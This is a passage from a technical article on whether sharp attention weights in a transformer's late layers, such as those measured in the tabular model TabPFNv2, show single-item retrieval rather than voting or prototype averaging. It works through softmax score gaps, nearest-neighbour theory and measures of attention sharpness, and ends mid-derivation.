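# Sharp attention in a transformer's late layers as evidence that it reads out a single retrieved item

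## What attention weights are, and what reading out one item would mean

A transformer is a neural network in which the parts of an input exchange information through attention, an operation that gives each part a numerical weight and mixes the parts according to those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and today's large language models build on it. Anyone who runs such a model can inspect the weights, and sometimes nearly all of the weight is on a single part of the input. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Biloš, Wilson and colleagues measured this in TabPFNv2, a model that predicts missing entries in tables, and found that the largest weight at one late layer averaged 0.925 out of a possible 1. A high weight does not by itself establish that the model finds the one example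 that matters and copies its answer, and Biloš and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as a vote among examples.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a fragment of one; in a model for tables, it may be a single cell or a whole row. Each token gets a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these vectors in sequence. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

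Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector already at a position rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the answer position into one score, or logit, per possible answer, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities. Because everything in the residual stream is added, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write the logits as a sum, with one term each for every attention head, every MLP and the original token vector.

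An attention head is one of several units that run side by side in a layer's attention part. Take one head at one position, the query position. A learned matrix turns the vector there into a query $q$. Two more learned matrices turn the vector at each position $i$ within the head's reach into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head then computes

$$s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad o=\sum_i a_i v_i ,$$

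where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The score $s_i$ measures how well item $i$ matches the query. The middle formula, the softmax, makes the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and because of the exponential a lead of 3 in score means about twenty times the weight. The head's result $o$ is the weighted sum of the values. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there for training: Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where the network learns very slowly.

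The weights $a_i$ form that head's attention distribution at that query position. They are spread over the context items, which are the things in the input that the model can attend to. The largest weight is the max weight, and attention is sharp when it is close to 1. Entropy, which measures how spread out the weights are, gives a fuller description.

The output matrix maps $o$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the result is added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's work has two separable parts: queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form it arrives. An attention distribution shows only where the information comes from.

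### Answering from examples in the input

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters, the numbers set during training. Attention weights, by contrast, are computed anew for each input. In a simple case from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the prompt lists a dozen sentences, each followed by an invented label, "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. Given a new complaint, the model answers "bar". Nothing in its training tied "bar" to complaints, so the association must come from the prompt.

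A tabular foundation model does the same with spreadsheets. It receives a table of labelled rows and new, unlabelled rows, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass through the network. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents TabPFN, which learned to do this from around 100 million synthetic tables and needs no training on the table it is given.

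What counts as a context item depends on how a model divides a table into tokens. TabPFNv2 keeps one token per cell and alternates attention along rows with attention along columns, so retrieval depends on attention from a new row to the labelled rows, within one column at a time. TabICLv2, a rival model, first compresses each row into a single token. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that the newer TabPFN-3 has returned to one token per example and has 24 layers. Findings about TabPFNv2, which has 12 layers, therefore concern an earlier generation.

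### Four ways to arrive at an answer

The readout is the step by which a model turns its internal representations into its answer. In a single-item readout the answer depends on the content of one context item. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, had this picture in mind when they described a network that points to the matching example and retrieves its label. Their formula is more general, though. It adds up the attention on all the examples of each class:

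$$\hat p(c)=\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=c],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of item $i$ and the bracket equals 1 when that label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. This is the attention-weighted vote. Biloš and colleagues apply it to TabPFNv2, averaging over the heads of one layer.

A prototype readout averages the representations of the examples in each class and assigns the query to the class with the nearest average, as in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017). The query does not need to attend to individual examples at the moment of decision. This rule closely reproduces the classifications of TabICLv2, a model in which Biloš and colleagues found no sharp attention at any layer.

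The answer may also depend little on the examples. If the labels in the prompt were "positive" and "negative" instead of "foo" and "bar", a language model could classify the complaint using what its parameters already store about those words. When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, part of the model's preference followed the examples and part followed the words' meaning. The second part lay outside the retrieval mechanism they had traced.

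A small case shows how far the three example-based rules can diverge. Suppose a model represents five labelled items as points on a line, with the query at 0, and a head scores each item by minus its squared distance from the query. (A dot product can do this if each key includes its own squared position.) The softmax then gives these weights:

| Item | Class | Position | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
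| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | B | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 3 | B | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | C | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | C | −1.4 | 0.07 |

Copying the label of the item with the largest attention weight gives A. The vote gives B, with a total of 0.46 against 0.40 for A and 0.14 for C. The prototype rule gives C, because the class averages are at 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, and the query is also at 0.

If every score is multiplied by ten, item 1 takes 0.98 of the weight, the two B items share the remaining 0.02, and the vote switches to A. Whenever one item has more than half the weight, its class wins the vote whatever the other labels are. Copying and voting therefore give the same answer when attention is sharp, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, but relabelling another item can. Relabelling item 2 does not affect a copied answer, while it shifts the vote's probabilities by about 0.02. The prototype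 rule still gives C because the representations have not changed. A model could contain a head this sharp and still answer by class averages.

Some designs also make voting and averaging indistinguishable. With one example per class, each class average is just that example, and Snell and colleagues note that their method is then equivalent to matching networks.

Each layer of TabPFNv2 has six heads for attention between rows, and Biloš and colleagues found that the vote signal at the sharp layer was spread across all six. If each head put nearly all its weight on a different row, every attention distribution would be sharp, but the layer would still be reading from six rows.

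Which of these readouts a model uses matters to a wider disagreement about what tabular models do. Hollmann and colleagues describe TabPFN as approximating Bayesian prediction, with the synthetic training tables as the prior. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, find that account unsatisfying. They trained a model on a single real table of handwritten digits, and it predicted California housing prices well despite having seen nothing like housing data in training. They argue that these models mostly retrieve relevant examples and aggregate them. How much the models aggregate remains open, since there would be almost no aggregation if nearly all the attention weight fell on one example.

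### From a sharp weight to a copied answer

The inference from sharp attention to a single-item readout is a chain of four claims:

1. The weights are sharp.
2. The sharp weight falls on a relevant item.
3. That item's content is what the head passes on.
4. The model's answer depends on it.

Any of them can fail, even when all the earlier ones hold.

Sharpness is a property of one head at one query position on one input. Reports usually give averages, which may not match any individual case. For example, a head with a maximum weight of 1.0 on half its inputs and 0.2 on the other half has a mean of 0.6. Averaging can also hide sharpness. If six heads each concentrate their attention on a different row, their pooled distribution looks diffuse.

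Relevance can fail because the softmax weights always sum to one, even when nothing in the input matches the query. In language models, the unused weight often goes to an attention sink, typically the first token. In Gao and Gao's few-shot prompts, when no label occurred more than once, the heads that normally fetch labels attended to the start of the prompt instead, and the model favoured no label. A head in that state can have a high maximum weight without retrieving anything.

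How much an item contributes depends on both its attention weight and the size of its value vector, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights leave out the vector's size. If item 1 in the example has a weight of 0.98 and a value vector of length 0.1, and item 2 has a weight of 0.02 and a vector of length 10, then item 1 contributes about 0.1 and item 2 contributes 0.2.

By the time a late head reads a position, earlier layers have added other information to its residual stream. In the models that Gao and Gao studied, about twenty middle-layer heads write the class of each example sentence into the position of the label that follows it. Later heads match the query against that class and copy the label. The class and the label travel separately. Exchanging the labels throughout a prompt changed the answer through the values, while replacing an example's sentence with one of the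 opposite class changed it through the keys. The architecture also allows a position to accumulate a summary of a whole class, and a head with all its weight on such a position would be reading an average even though it attends to only one position.

Dependence is the hardest of the four to infer from attention weights, because each head supplies only one term of the sum that forms the logits. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing a significant fraction of a model's heads did not necessarily hurt its performance. In Gao and Gao's language models, no head directly added more than 0.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) to the answer's logit, so a lead of 1.3 nats, or odds of nearly four to one, took at least seven heads. About two dozen heads instead lower the score of whichever label came last in the prompt. Removing them nearly tripled the model's margin for the correct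 answer but left the model biased towards that last label.

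## When softmax attention acts as a nearest-neighbour rule

The one-nearest-neighbour rule, the classical single-item readout, gives a query the label of the most similar stored example. Softmax attention can come arbitrarily close to this rule. How close a head comes depends on the gap between the best match's score and the other scores, and on the number of other items.

### Attention as a similarity-weighted average

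In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson separately described a way to estimate an unknown value from known ones: average the known values, giving each a weight that shrinks with its distance from the point of interest. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the method an early precursor of today's attention mechanisms. With a query $q$, keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and a bell-shaped (Gaussian) weighting function, or kernel, the Nadaraya-Watson estimate is

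$$\hat v(q)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|q-k_i\|^2/2h^2}\,v_i}{\sum_j e^{-\|q-k_j\|^2/2h^2}} .$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how far away an item can lie and still count.

*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that softmax attention is this same estimate when all queries and keys have length 1. In that case $\|q-k_i\|^2=2-2\,q\cdot k_i$, so each exponential is the product of $e^{-1/h^2}$, which is the same for every item and cancels, and $e^{q\cdot k_i/h^2}$. This leaves a softmax of the dot products divided by $h^2$. That divisor is the softmax's temperature, $\theta$, so the bandwidth is the square root of the temperature. Transformers divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which amounts to a bandwidth of $d_k^{1/4}$.

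If all the keys have the same length, the largest attention weight falls on the key nearest the query. The squared distance between the query $q$ and a key $k_i$ is $\|q\|^2+\|k_i\|^2-2\,q\cdot k_i$. The first two terms are then the same for every item, so the items with the highest scores are also the nearest. *IceFormer* (2024), a method for running transformers faster on ordinary processors, uses this to find the top-weighted keys by nearest-neighbour search.

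Lowering the temperature $\theta$ gives the nearest item more of the weight. The ratio of item $i$'s weight to item $j$'s is $e^{(q\cdot k_i-q\cdot k_j)/\theta}$. As $\theta$ approaches 0, the ratio of the nearest item's weight to any other item's grows without limit, and the head's output approaches the nearest item's value. If that value is the item's label, the head follows the one-nearest-neighbour rule. In the earlier example of five items on a line, multiplying the scores by ten had the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. At any temperature above zero, every item keeps some weight. Santos and colleagues note that keeping only the $k$ highest scores before the softmax turns attention into a weighted $k$-nearest-neighbour rule.

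Ordinary transformers do not force their keys to have equal length, so a long key can outscore a closer one. For example, if a query is at (1, 0), one key is at the same point and another is at (3, 3), the scores are 1 and 3. At temperature 1, the distant key gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of the identical one. Anyone interpreting a sharp head as a nearest-neighbour lookup should therefore check the key lengths first. Santos and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by using Memory Mosaics, an architecture in which a single normalised vector serves as both query and key.

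*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that classical kernel regression measures distance between the original variables, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity from the responses. A head could therefore follow the nearest-neighbour rule exactly in its own key space and still give a different result from a nearest-neighbour search over the table's columns.

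Such a layer can be correctly described as gradient descent as well as kernel regression. In *Softmax > Linear* (2025), Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh prove that a softmax layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model, on a classifier fitted to the examples in the prompt. Their formula adds up the attention weights on each class, multiplies the totals by a learned constant $c$ and applies a second softmax. This picks the same class as an attention-weighted vote but gives different probabilities. With $c=5$, totals of 0.9 and 0.1 become odds of about 55 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. So if a model picks the same classes as the vote but with different probabilities, the difference is weak evidence against voting.

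### How far ahead the best match must be

Suppose that one item scores $D$ above each of the other $n-1$ items, which all have the same score $s$, and let the scores already include any division by the temperature. The top item's weight is $e^{s+D}$ divided by $e^{s+D}+(n-1)e^{s}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s+D}$ gives

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-D}},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad D=\ln(n-1)+\ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

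The first term of the required lead depends only on the number of rivals, and the second depends only on the desired weight. Biloš and colleagues found an average maximum weight of 0.925 in TabPFNv2, for which the second term is 2.5.

| Number of items | Lead needed for a weight of 0.5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.925 | Weight when the lead is 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0.999 |
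| 100 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 0.11 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of items adds 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the score lead required for the top item to keep the same attention weight. With a lead of 9.4, a head looks like a lookup among 1,000 items but like a broad average among 100,000, even though it gives its best match the same score in both cases.

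In practice, rivals' scores vary, which makes sharpness harder to reach. If the runner-up trails by only 1, the top weight cannot exceed 0.73, however low the other scores are. If the rivals' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the lead over their mean has to be about 2 larger than the table indicates. Keys whose scores lie outside a logarithmic window below the maximum contribute little in total, a fact that *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) uses to speed up the calculation. Among 1,000 keys, those that trail the top score by more than 11.5 together hold at most about 1% of the weight.

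A head with the standard scaling can't produce leads this large if its queries and keys have length 1. With $d_k=64$, dot products between −1 and 1 become scores between −0.125 and 0.125, so no item can have more than 1.3 times the weight of another. A sharp head must have longer vectors. If the entries of the query and keys have a typical size of 1, the vectors have length 8, and a perfect match scores 8 while an unrelated (perpendicular) key scores 0. The match then gets a weight of 0.97 among 100 items, but only 0.75 among 1,000.

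### Why sharpness fades in longer inputs

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a fixed transformer cannot keep its attention sharp indefinitely as its input grows. Their starting point is a lemma with two assumptions: the temperature is above zero, and all scores stay between fixed limits $m$ and $M$ however many items there are. Writing $\delta=M-m$ for the spread, every weight then satisfies

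$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta}\;\le\; a_i\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

The numerator of the softmax is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and the denominator has $n$ terms, each at least $e^{m/\theta}$, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound follows in the same way. Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ do not change with $n$, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

The theorem also assumes that the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, which keeps a transformer's scores within such limits. The token vectors then lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map a closed and bounded region to another one, and attention produces weighted averages, which stay within the region spanned by the vectors they average. The queries and keys in every layer, and therefore their dot products, remain within limits that do not depend on the length of the input. For any threshold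 $\varepsilon$, every weight of a head that attends to the whole input falls below $\varepsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta/\theta}/\varepsilon$.

Veličković and colleagues saw the effect in a small model with one attention head, which they trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the right item on sets of that size, but its weights spread towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the set size. Attention in the first-layer heads of Google's language model Gemma 2B also dispersed as the list of numbers in a prompt grew. One explanation they offer is that training stops widening the lead once attention is sharp, because the gradient that would lower the other scores vanishes. A head trained on sets of up to 16 items would then learn a lead large enough for 16 items but not for many more.

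The theorem concerns a limit, and the length at which it matters depends strongly on the spread. Veličković and colleagues fed Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 across its heads, with an average of 5.69. Attention is sharpest when one item has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest, in which case the spread can replace $D$ in the score-gap formula. At the average spread, a head attending to 4,000 tokens could put at most about 0.07 of its weight on any one of them, and it could reach 0.5 only with about 300 tokens or fewer. At the widest spread, the maximum weight could stay above 0.5 up to about 2.6 million tokens, so a few heads can remain sharp at lengths where most cannot.

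The proof assumes a finite vocabulary only to obtain a bounded set of inputs, so it would also apply to a model that reads tables of real numbers and rescales and clips the columns to a fixed range. A model can avoid the proof's conclusion by changing its temperature with the length of the input, and Santos and colleagues cite recent models that do this. If a head multiplies its scores by $\ln n$, a lead of $c$ becomes $c\ln n$, and the top weight approaches 1 for any $c$ above 1. Setting a trained model's temperature to zero also guarantees sharpness, but Veličković and colleagues warn that it lowers accuracy, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item.

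Maximum weights from inputs of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. A weight of 0.99 among 10 items implies a lead of 6.8, while a weight of 0.55 among 10,000 implies a lead of 9.4, so the head with the lower maximum weight separates its best match from the others more strongly. A fair comparison either keeps the number of items fixed or converts each weight into the lead it implies.

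### What training does to the temperature

A transformer's designers choose the scaling factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, but training sets the lengths of queries and keys, and so the effective temperature. The theorems about this process cover models far simpler than those in use, most with a single layer and a single head, trained on synthetic points. They show that training can produce certain rules, but not that it does so in a large model, which could learn many others.

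Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, ask what bandwidth is best for one softmax head that has to predict numerical labels from noisy examples. An answer copied from one example has all of that example's noise. Averaging over $m$ examples divides the variance of the noise by $m$, but includes more distant examples whose true labels differ from the query's. They prove that the best bandwidth shrinks as the functions in the training tasks become steeper and grows as the labels become noisier. Uniform attention is optimal if every function is constant, while the best head attends only to the nearest example if each example determines the label of every point closer to it than to any other example.

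The window is part of the trained weights, and Collins and colleagues also prove that performance suffers if the test functions are steeper or flatter than those in training. When the labels depend on only a few directions in the data, the best head ignores the others, so which points count as "nearest" also depends on the training tasks. If the same trade-off holds in larger models, sharp attention in a tabular model may reflect the synthetic tables it was trained on as much as the table it is given.

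*One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examines whether gradient descent reaches the nearest-neighbour rule. Each training prompt contains points drawn uniformly from a sphere with labels of +1 or −1 that may be pure noise, and the correct answer for the query is the label of the nearest point. The model is one softmax layer with a fixed value matrix. Li and colleagues prove that its error converges to zero if there are enough points and the initial weights keep the query from attending to itself. During training, the multiplier on the dot products grows without limit, which corresponds to a temperature falling towards zero.

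Their second theorem covers new prompts with any bounded labels, as long as the points stay on the sphere. The trained layer's prediction is close to that of the nearest-neighbour rule unless some point with a different label is almost as near as the nearest one. If several points with the same label are equally near, the layer can divide its attention among them and still give the nearest neighbour's answer, so the theorem does not guarantee sharp attention. Li and colleagues also trained the model on nearest-neighbour labels, so the theorem shows that the layer can learn the rule but does not imply that training on ordinary tasks would lead to it.

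Taking a majority among the three nearest items is harder for one layer. Consider five items whose scores fall in equal steps, labelled A, B, B, A and A from nearest to farthest. The three-nearest-neighbour answer is B. At a low temperature the first item dominates and the vote gives A, while at a high temperature the last two items add enough weight for A to win. No temperature in between gives B more than 0.43 of the weight. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, prove more generally that for any odd $K$ from 3 up to two less than the number of items, and for any fixed weights, some well-separated input makes the one-layer model give the wrong answer.

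The same layer succeeds if it can use chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate tokens and then reads them back. In Wu and Cao's construction, each step retrieves one neighbour, adds its label to a running total and marks the neighbour's position in the new token. At the next step, the marker lowers that item's score. On a sphere, similarities lie between −1 and 1, so a penalty of 2 on that scale is enough to put a used item below every unused one, and attention moves to the next nearest. After $K$ retrievals, the sign of the total is the majority label. Gradient descent finds this solution even when the training signal covers only the first retrieval.

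In the limit, each step of this procedure puts all the weight on one item, but the answer is a vote among $K$ items. Someone who recorded only the last step would see attention on a single item and wrongly conclude that the answer came from that item alone.

### When only one item matters

Li and colleagues and Wu and Cao use tasks that define relevance by distance. In *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) study a task in which exactly one token, whose position varies between inputs, determines the answer. A hidden direction $k^*$ marks the relevant token, and a second hidden direction $v^*$ converts its content into the answer. A linear model applied to the whole sequence does no better than a constant guess. A simplified attention layer can learn both directions by gradient descent, but to simplify the mathematics, Marion and colleagues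 replaced the softmax with a function that acts on each token separately.

In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025), Duranthon, Marion and colleagues restore the softmax and allow the length to vary. They prove that softmax attention can achieve the lowest error possible for any predictor, while linear attention, which drops the exponential and the normalisation, cannot. In one version of the task, the relevant token is the one farthest along $k^*$. As the sequence grows, linear attention's error on this version approaches that of always guessing zero, while softmax attention predicts perfectly.

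In their optimal solution, the weight on each token equals the probability, given the input, that this token is the relevant one. Attention is therefore sharp when the mark is strong and uniform when it is absent, even though the true answer still depends on a single token. The maximum weight in this setting measures how well the input identifies the relevant token's location. So attention can be diffuse in a task with one right item, just as it can be sharp in Wu and Cao's task, which has several.

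### One stored pattern or an average of several

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, reach similar conclusions from the theory of associative memory. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and, given a partial or noisy one, moves step by step towards a stable state. In their continuous version, one step replaces the current state $\xi$ with

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=\sum_i a_i x_i,\qquad a=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,x_1\cdot\xi,\ldots,\beta\,x_n\cdot\xi),$$

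where the $x_i$ are the stored patterns. With $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$ and learned matrices to produce queries, keys and values, this is the attention formula.

The network has three kinds of stable state. A pattern well separated from the others has a stable state close to it alone. A group of patterns that resemble one another and differ from the rest has a stable state near the group's average. If no pattern stands out, the network settles near the average of all of them. Which kind occurs near pattern $i$ depends on its separation $\Delta_i$, the dot product of the pattern with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. For a query close enough to a well-separated pattern, the error after one step is at most a constant times $(n-1)e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$, with $\Delta_i$ reduced somewhat to account for the query's distance from the pattern. This expression has the same form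 as the one in the score-gap formula, with $\beta\Delta_i$ in place of $D$.

The intermediate state is a natural outcome for labelled data, where examples of a class often resemble one another. A head in that state would divide its weight over a group of $m$ similar items, so its maximum weight would be about $1/m$. Ramsauer and colleagues report that higher layers in the trained transformers they examined mostly averaged over such subsets. The theory therefore allows sharp retrieval in late layers but does not predict it by default. The theorems about where repeated steps end also do not carry over directly to a transformer, which takes only one step per layer and uses new matrices each time.

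### Classification spread over several layers

A transformer with several layers can do more than take a weighted average of labels. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers can approximate local polynomial estimators, which fit a curve to the examples near the query, and that they attain the best possible rate of error. This proof is about what a transformer can compute with suitable weights. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts a rule from trained models.

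They trained transformers of up to five layers on prompts with 64 labelled points in three classes. To make the weights readable, they also trained versions in which each layer received the features and the classes in a randomly shuffled order, so that the weights could not depend on arbitrary coordinates. The two kinds of model gave almost identical probabilities. The weights of the shuffled version simplified to

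$$A=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha XX^\top+\gamma YY^\top),\qquad X\leftarrow X+\alpha' AX,\qquad Y\leftarrow Y+\gamma' AY,$$

where $X$ holds the features, $Y$ the (centred) labels, and $A$ one attention distribution for each item. At every layer, an item moves towards an average of the items that resemble it in features and label. The procedure is close to mean shift, a classical clustering method that repeatedly moves each point towards the local average. The query starts without a label, so at first it moves according to its features alone and gathers evidence for a class as it goes. This rule accounted for about 90% of the variance in the outputs of the original, unshuffled models.

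Lutz and colleagues prove that, if the classes are well separated and the query starts closer to the right one, the margin in favour of that class grows exponentially with depth. The evidence that trained models follow the rule is experimental. In a further experiment, they gave a model 8 labelled points and a growing number of unlabelled ones, and its accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80%. A model that only copied the label of the nearest labelled item would not have benefited from the additional points.

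When label agreement dominates the scores, each labelled item attends to its whole class. With 64 examples in three classes and roughly equal weights within a class, the maximum weight would be about 0.05. The 0.925 measured in TabPFNv2 is far too high for such averaging at the sharp layer, but it does not rule out averaging in earlier layers. By the later layers of the mean-shift process, the items of a class have moved towards their common average, which is one way a single position could come to summarise its class. Lutz and colleagues left out MLPs, normalisation and multiple heads to recover the rule, so whether anything like it happens in a model such as TabPFNv2 still has to be tested on the model itself.

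## Computing max weight and entropy for one attention distribution

A sharpness measure reduces the $n$ weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ of one attention distribution to a single number, and two reasonable measures can rank the same two distributions in opposite orders.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max weight | $p=\max_i a_i$ | $1/n$ to 1 | none |
| Top-$k$ weight | sum of the $k$ largest $a_i$ | $k/n$ to 1 | none |
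| Shannon entropy | $H=-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i$ | 0 to $\ln n$ | nats |
| Normalised entropy | $H/\ln n$ | 0 to 1 | none |
| Exponential of entropy | $e^{H}$ | 1 to $n$ | items |
| Inverse participation ratio | $1/\sum_i a_i^2$ | 1 to $n$ | items |
| Rényi-2 entropy | $H_2=-\ln\sum_i a_i^2$ | 0 to $\ln n$ | nats |

### The largest weights

The max weight bears most directly on single-item readout, because it fixes how close the head's output comes to the top item's value. Let $v_1$ be that value and $\bar v$ the weighted average of all the other values. The output is $o=p\,v_1+(1-p)\,\bar v$, so

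$$o-v_1=(1-p)(\bar v-v_1).$$

At a max weight of 0.925, the output lies 7.5% of the way from the top item's value to the average of the rest. That distance is short unless some of the other value vectors are very long. The max weight is the same whether the remaining 7.5% goes to one other item or is spread over a thousand.

The top-$k$ weight measures how much of the output comes from the $k$ items with the most weight, as the max weight does for one item. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the share of attention weight at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and counted how many positions it took to reach each. They did this for every token that a language model wrote while solving mathematics problems. The count suits a head that reads three or four items equally, which is highly selective but has a low max weight.

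### Entropy and the effective number of items

Shannon entropy depends on every weight. Each item contributes its weight $a_i$ multiplied by $\ln(1/a_i)$, which grows as the weight shrinks, so a long tail of tiny weights can make up most of the total. An item with a weight of zero contributes nothing, by the convention that $0\ln 0=0$. Programs often add a constant such as $10^{-12}$ inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Dividing an entropy in nats by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. For example, two equal weights have an entropy of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

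Taking the exponential of the entropy converts it into an effective number of items. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of news reading, credits the idea to Hill (1973) and Jost (2006). In its example, someone who divides their reading equally among four topics has an effective number of four, and uneven reading across the same topics gives a lower value. If the entropy is in bits, the base is 2 instead of $e$.

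The inverse participation ratio is one over the sum of the squared weights. It also counts effective items, but squaring the weights leaves small ones with almost no effect. The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution pick the same item. Some authors call the ratio the participation ratio and use "inverse participation ratio" for the sum of squares itself. Rényi-2 entropy is the logarithm of the ratio, so it carries the same information.

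This second-order measure also reflects how easily the weights move when the scores change. If one score rises slightly, that item's weight rises at the rate $a_i(1-a_i)$. Adding these rates over all items gives $1-\sum_i a_i^2$, which is 0.5 for two equal weights but 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Veličković and colleagues suspected that this vanishing gradient stops training once attention is sharp. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) averages this total over heads to predict whether a language model has answered correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.736 across five models and five datasets. Sharper attention went with correct answers, but the total does not depend on which items the heads attended to.

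Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, set out the family to which these measures belong. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i a_i^{\alpha}.$$

The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ becomes the Shannon entropy $H$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and $\ln(1/p)$ as $\alpha$ grows without limit. A higher order gives more influence to the largest weights, and the entropy never increases with the order. Taking exponentials gives $n\ge e^{H}\ge 1/\sum_i a_i^2\ge 1/p$, so two papers that use different formulas to count effective items will get different numbers from the same head.

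Attention entropy differs from the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures uncertainty about the answer. Li, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between the two across 97,995 generated tokens.

### How the measures disagree

| Weights | Max weight | Top-5 weight | Entropy (nats) | Exponential of entropy | Inverse participation ratio | Items needed for 0.9 of the weight |
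|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5, and 1,000 items at 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.15 | 63 | 4.0 | 801 |
| 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.7, and 1,000 items at 0.0003 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 2.68 | 15 | 2.0 | 668 |

The first two distributions both have a max weight of 0.5. The exponential of the entropy gives effective counts of 2 and 63 items, while the inverse participation ratio gives 2 and 4. The ratio is only two items higher for the second distribution, even though a thousand weak items hold half of its weight.

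The difference matters for a vote because the result depends on the tail's total weight. Suppose one item of class A has a weight of 0.4 and 6,000 items of class B have weights of 0.0001 each. B wins the vote by 0.6 to 0.4. The inverse participation ratio is 6.2, which suggests that only a handful of items matter, while the exponential of the entropy is 362.

The measures rank the heads in the last two rows differently. The head with a weight of 0.7 is sharper by max weight and inverse participation ratio, while the head that reads three items is sharper by entropy. Max weight is the better guide to single-item readout here, because the first head's output is mostly one item's value and the second head's output is a blend.

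Li, Wu and colleagues also define a top-$k$ entropy, which is badly misleading in such cases. It keeps the $k$ largest weights, rescales them to sum to one and takes the entropy of the result. With $k=10$, the distribution with 1,000 weak items falls from 4.15 nats to 0.07, because the top ten exclude nearly all of its tail. The pair of equal weights stays at 0.69, so the far more diffuse distribution appears sharper. Reporting the combined weight of the top $k$ items as well would reveal the problem, since the ten items hold only half of the total.

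### How max weight and entropy limit each other

No weight exceeds $p$, so every factor $\ln(1/a_i)$ is at least $\ln(1/p)$. The entropy is the weighted average of these factors, so it is at least $-\ln p$.

For the upper limit, think of drawing an item in two steps. The first step settles whether the draw is the top item, and the uncertainty in that is the two-outcome entropy $h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. With probability $1-p$ a second step picks one of the others. Hence

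$$H=h(p)+(1-p)H_{\text{rest}},$$

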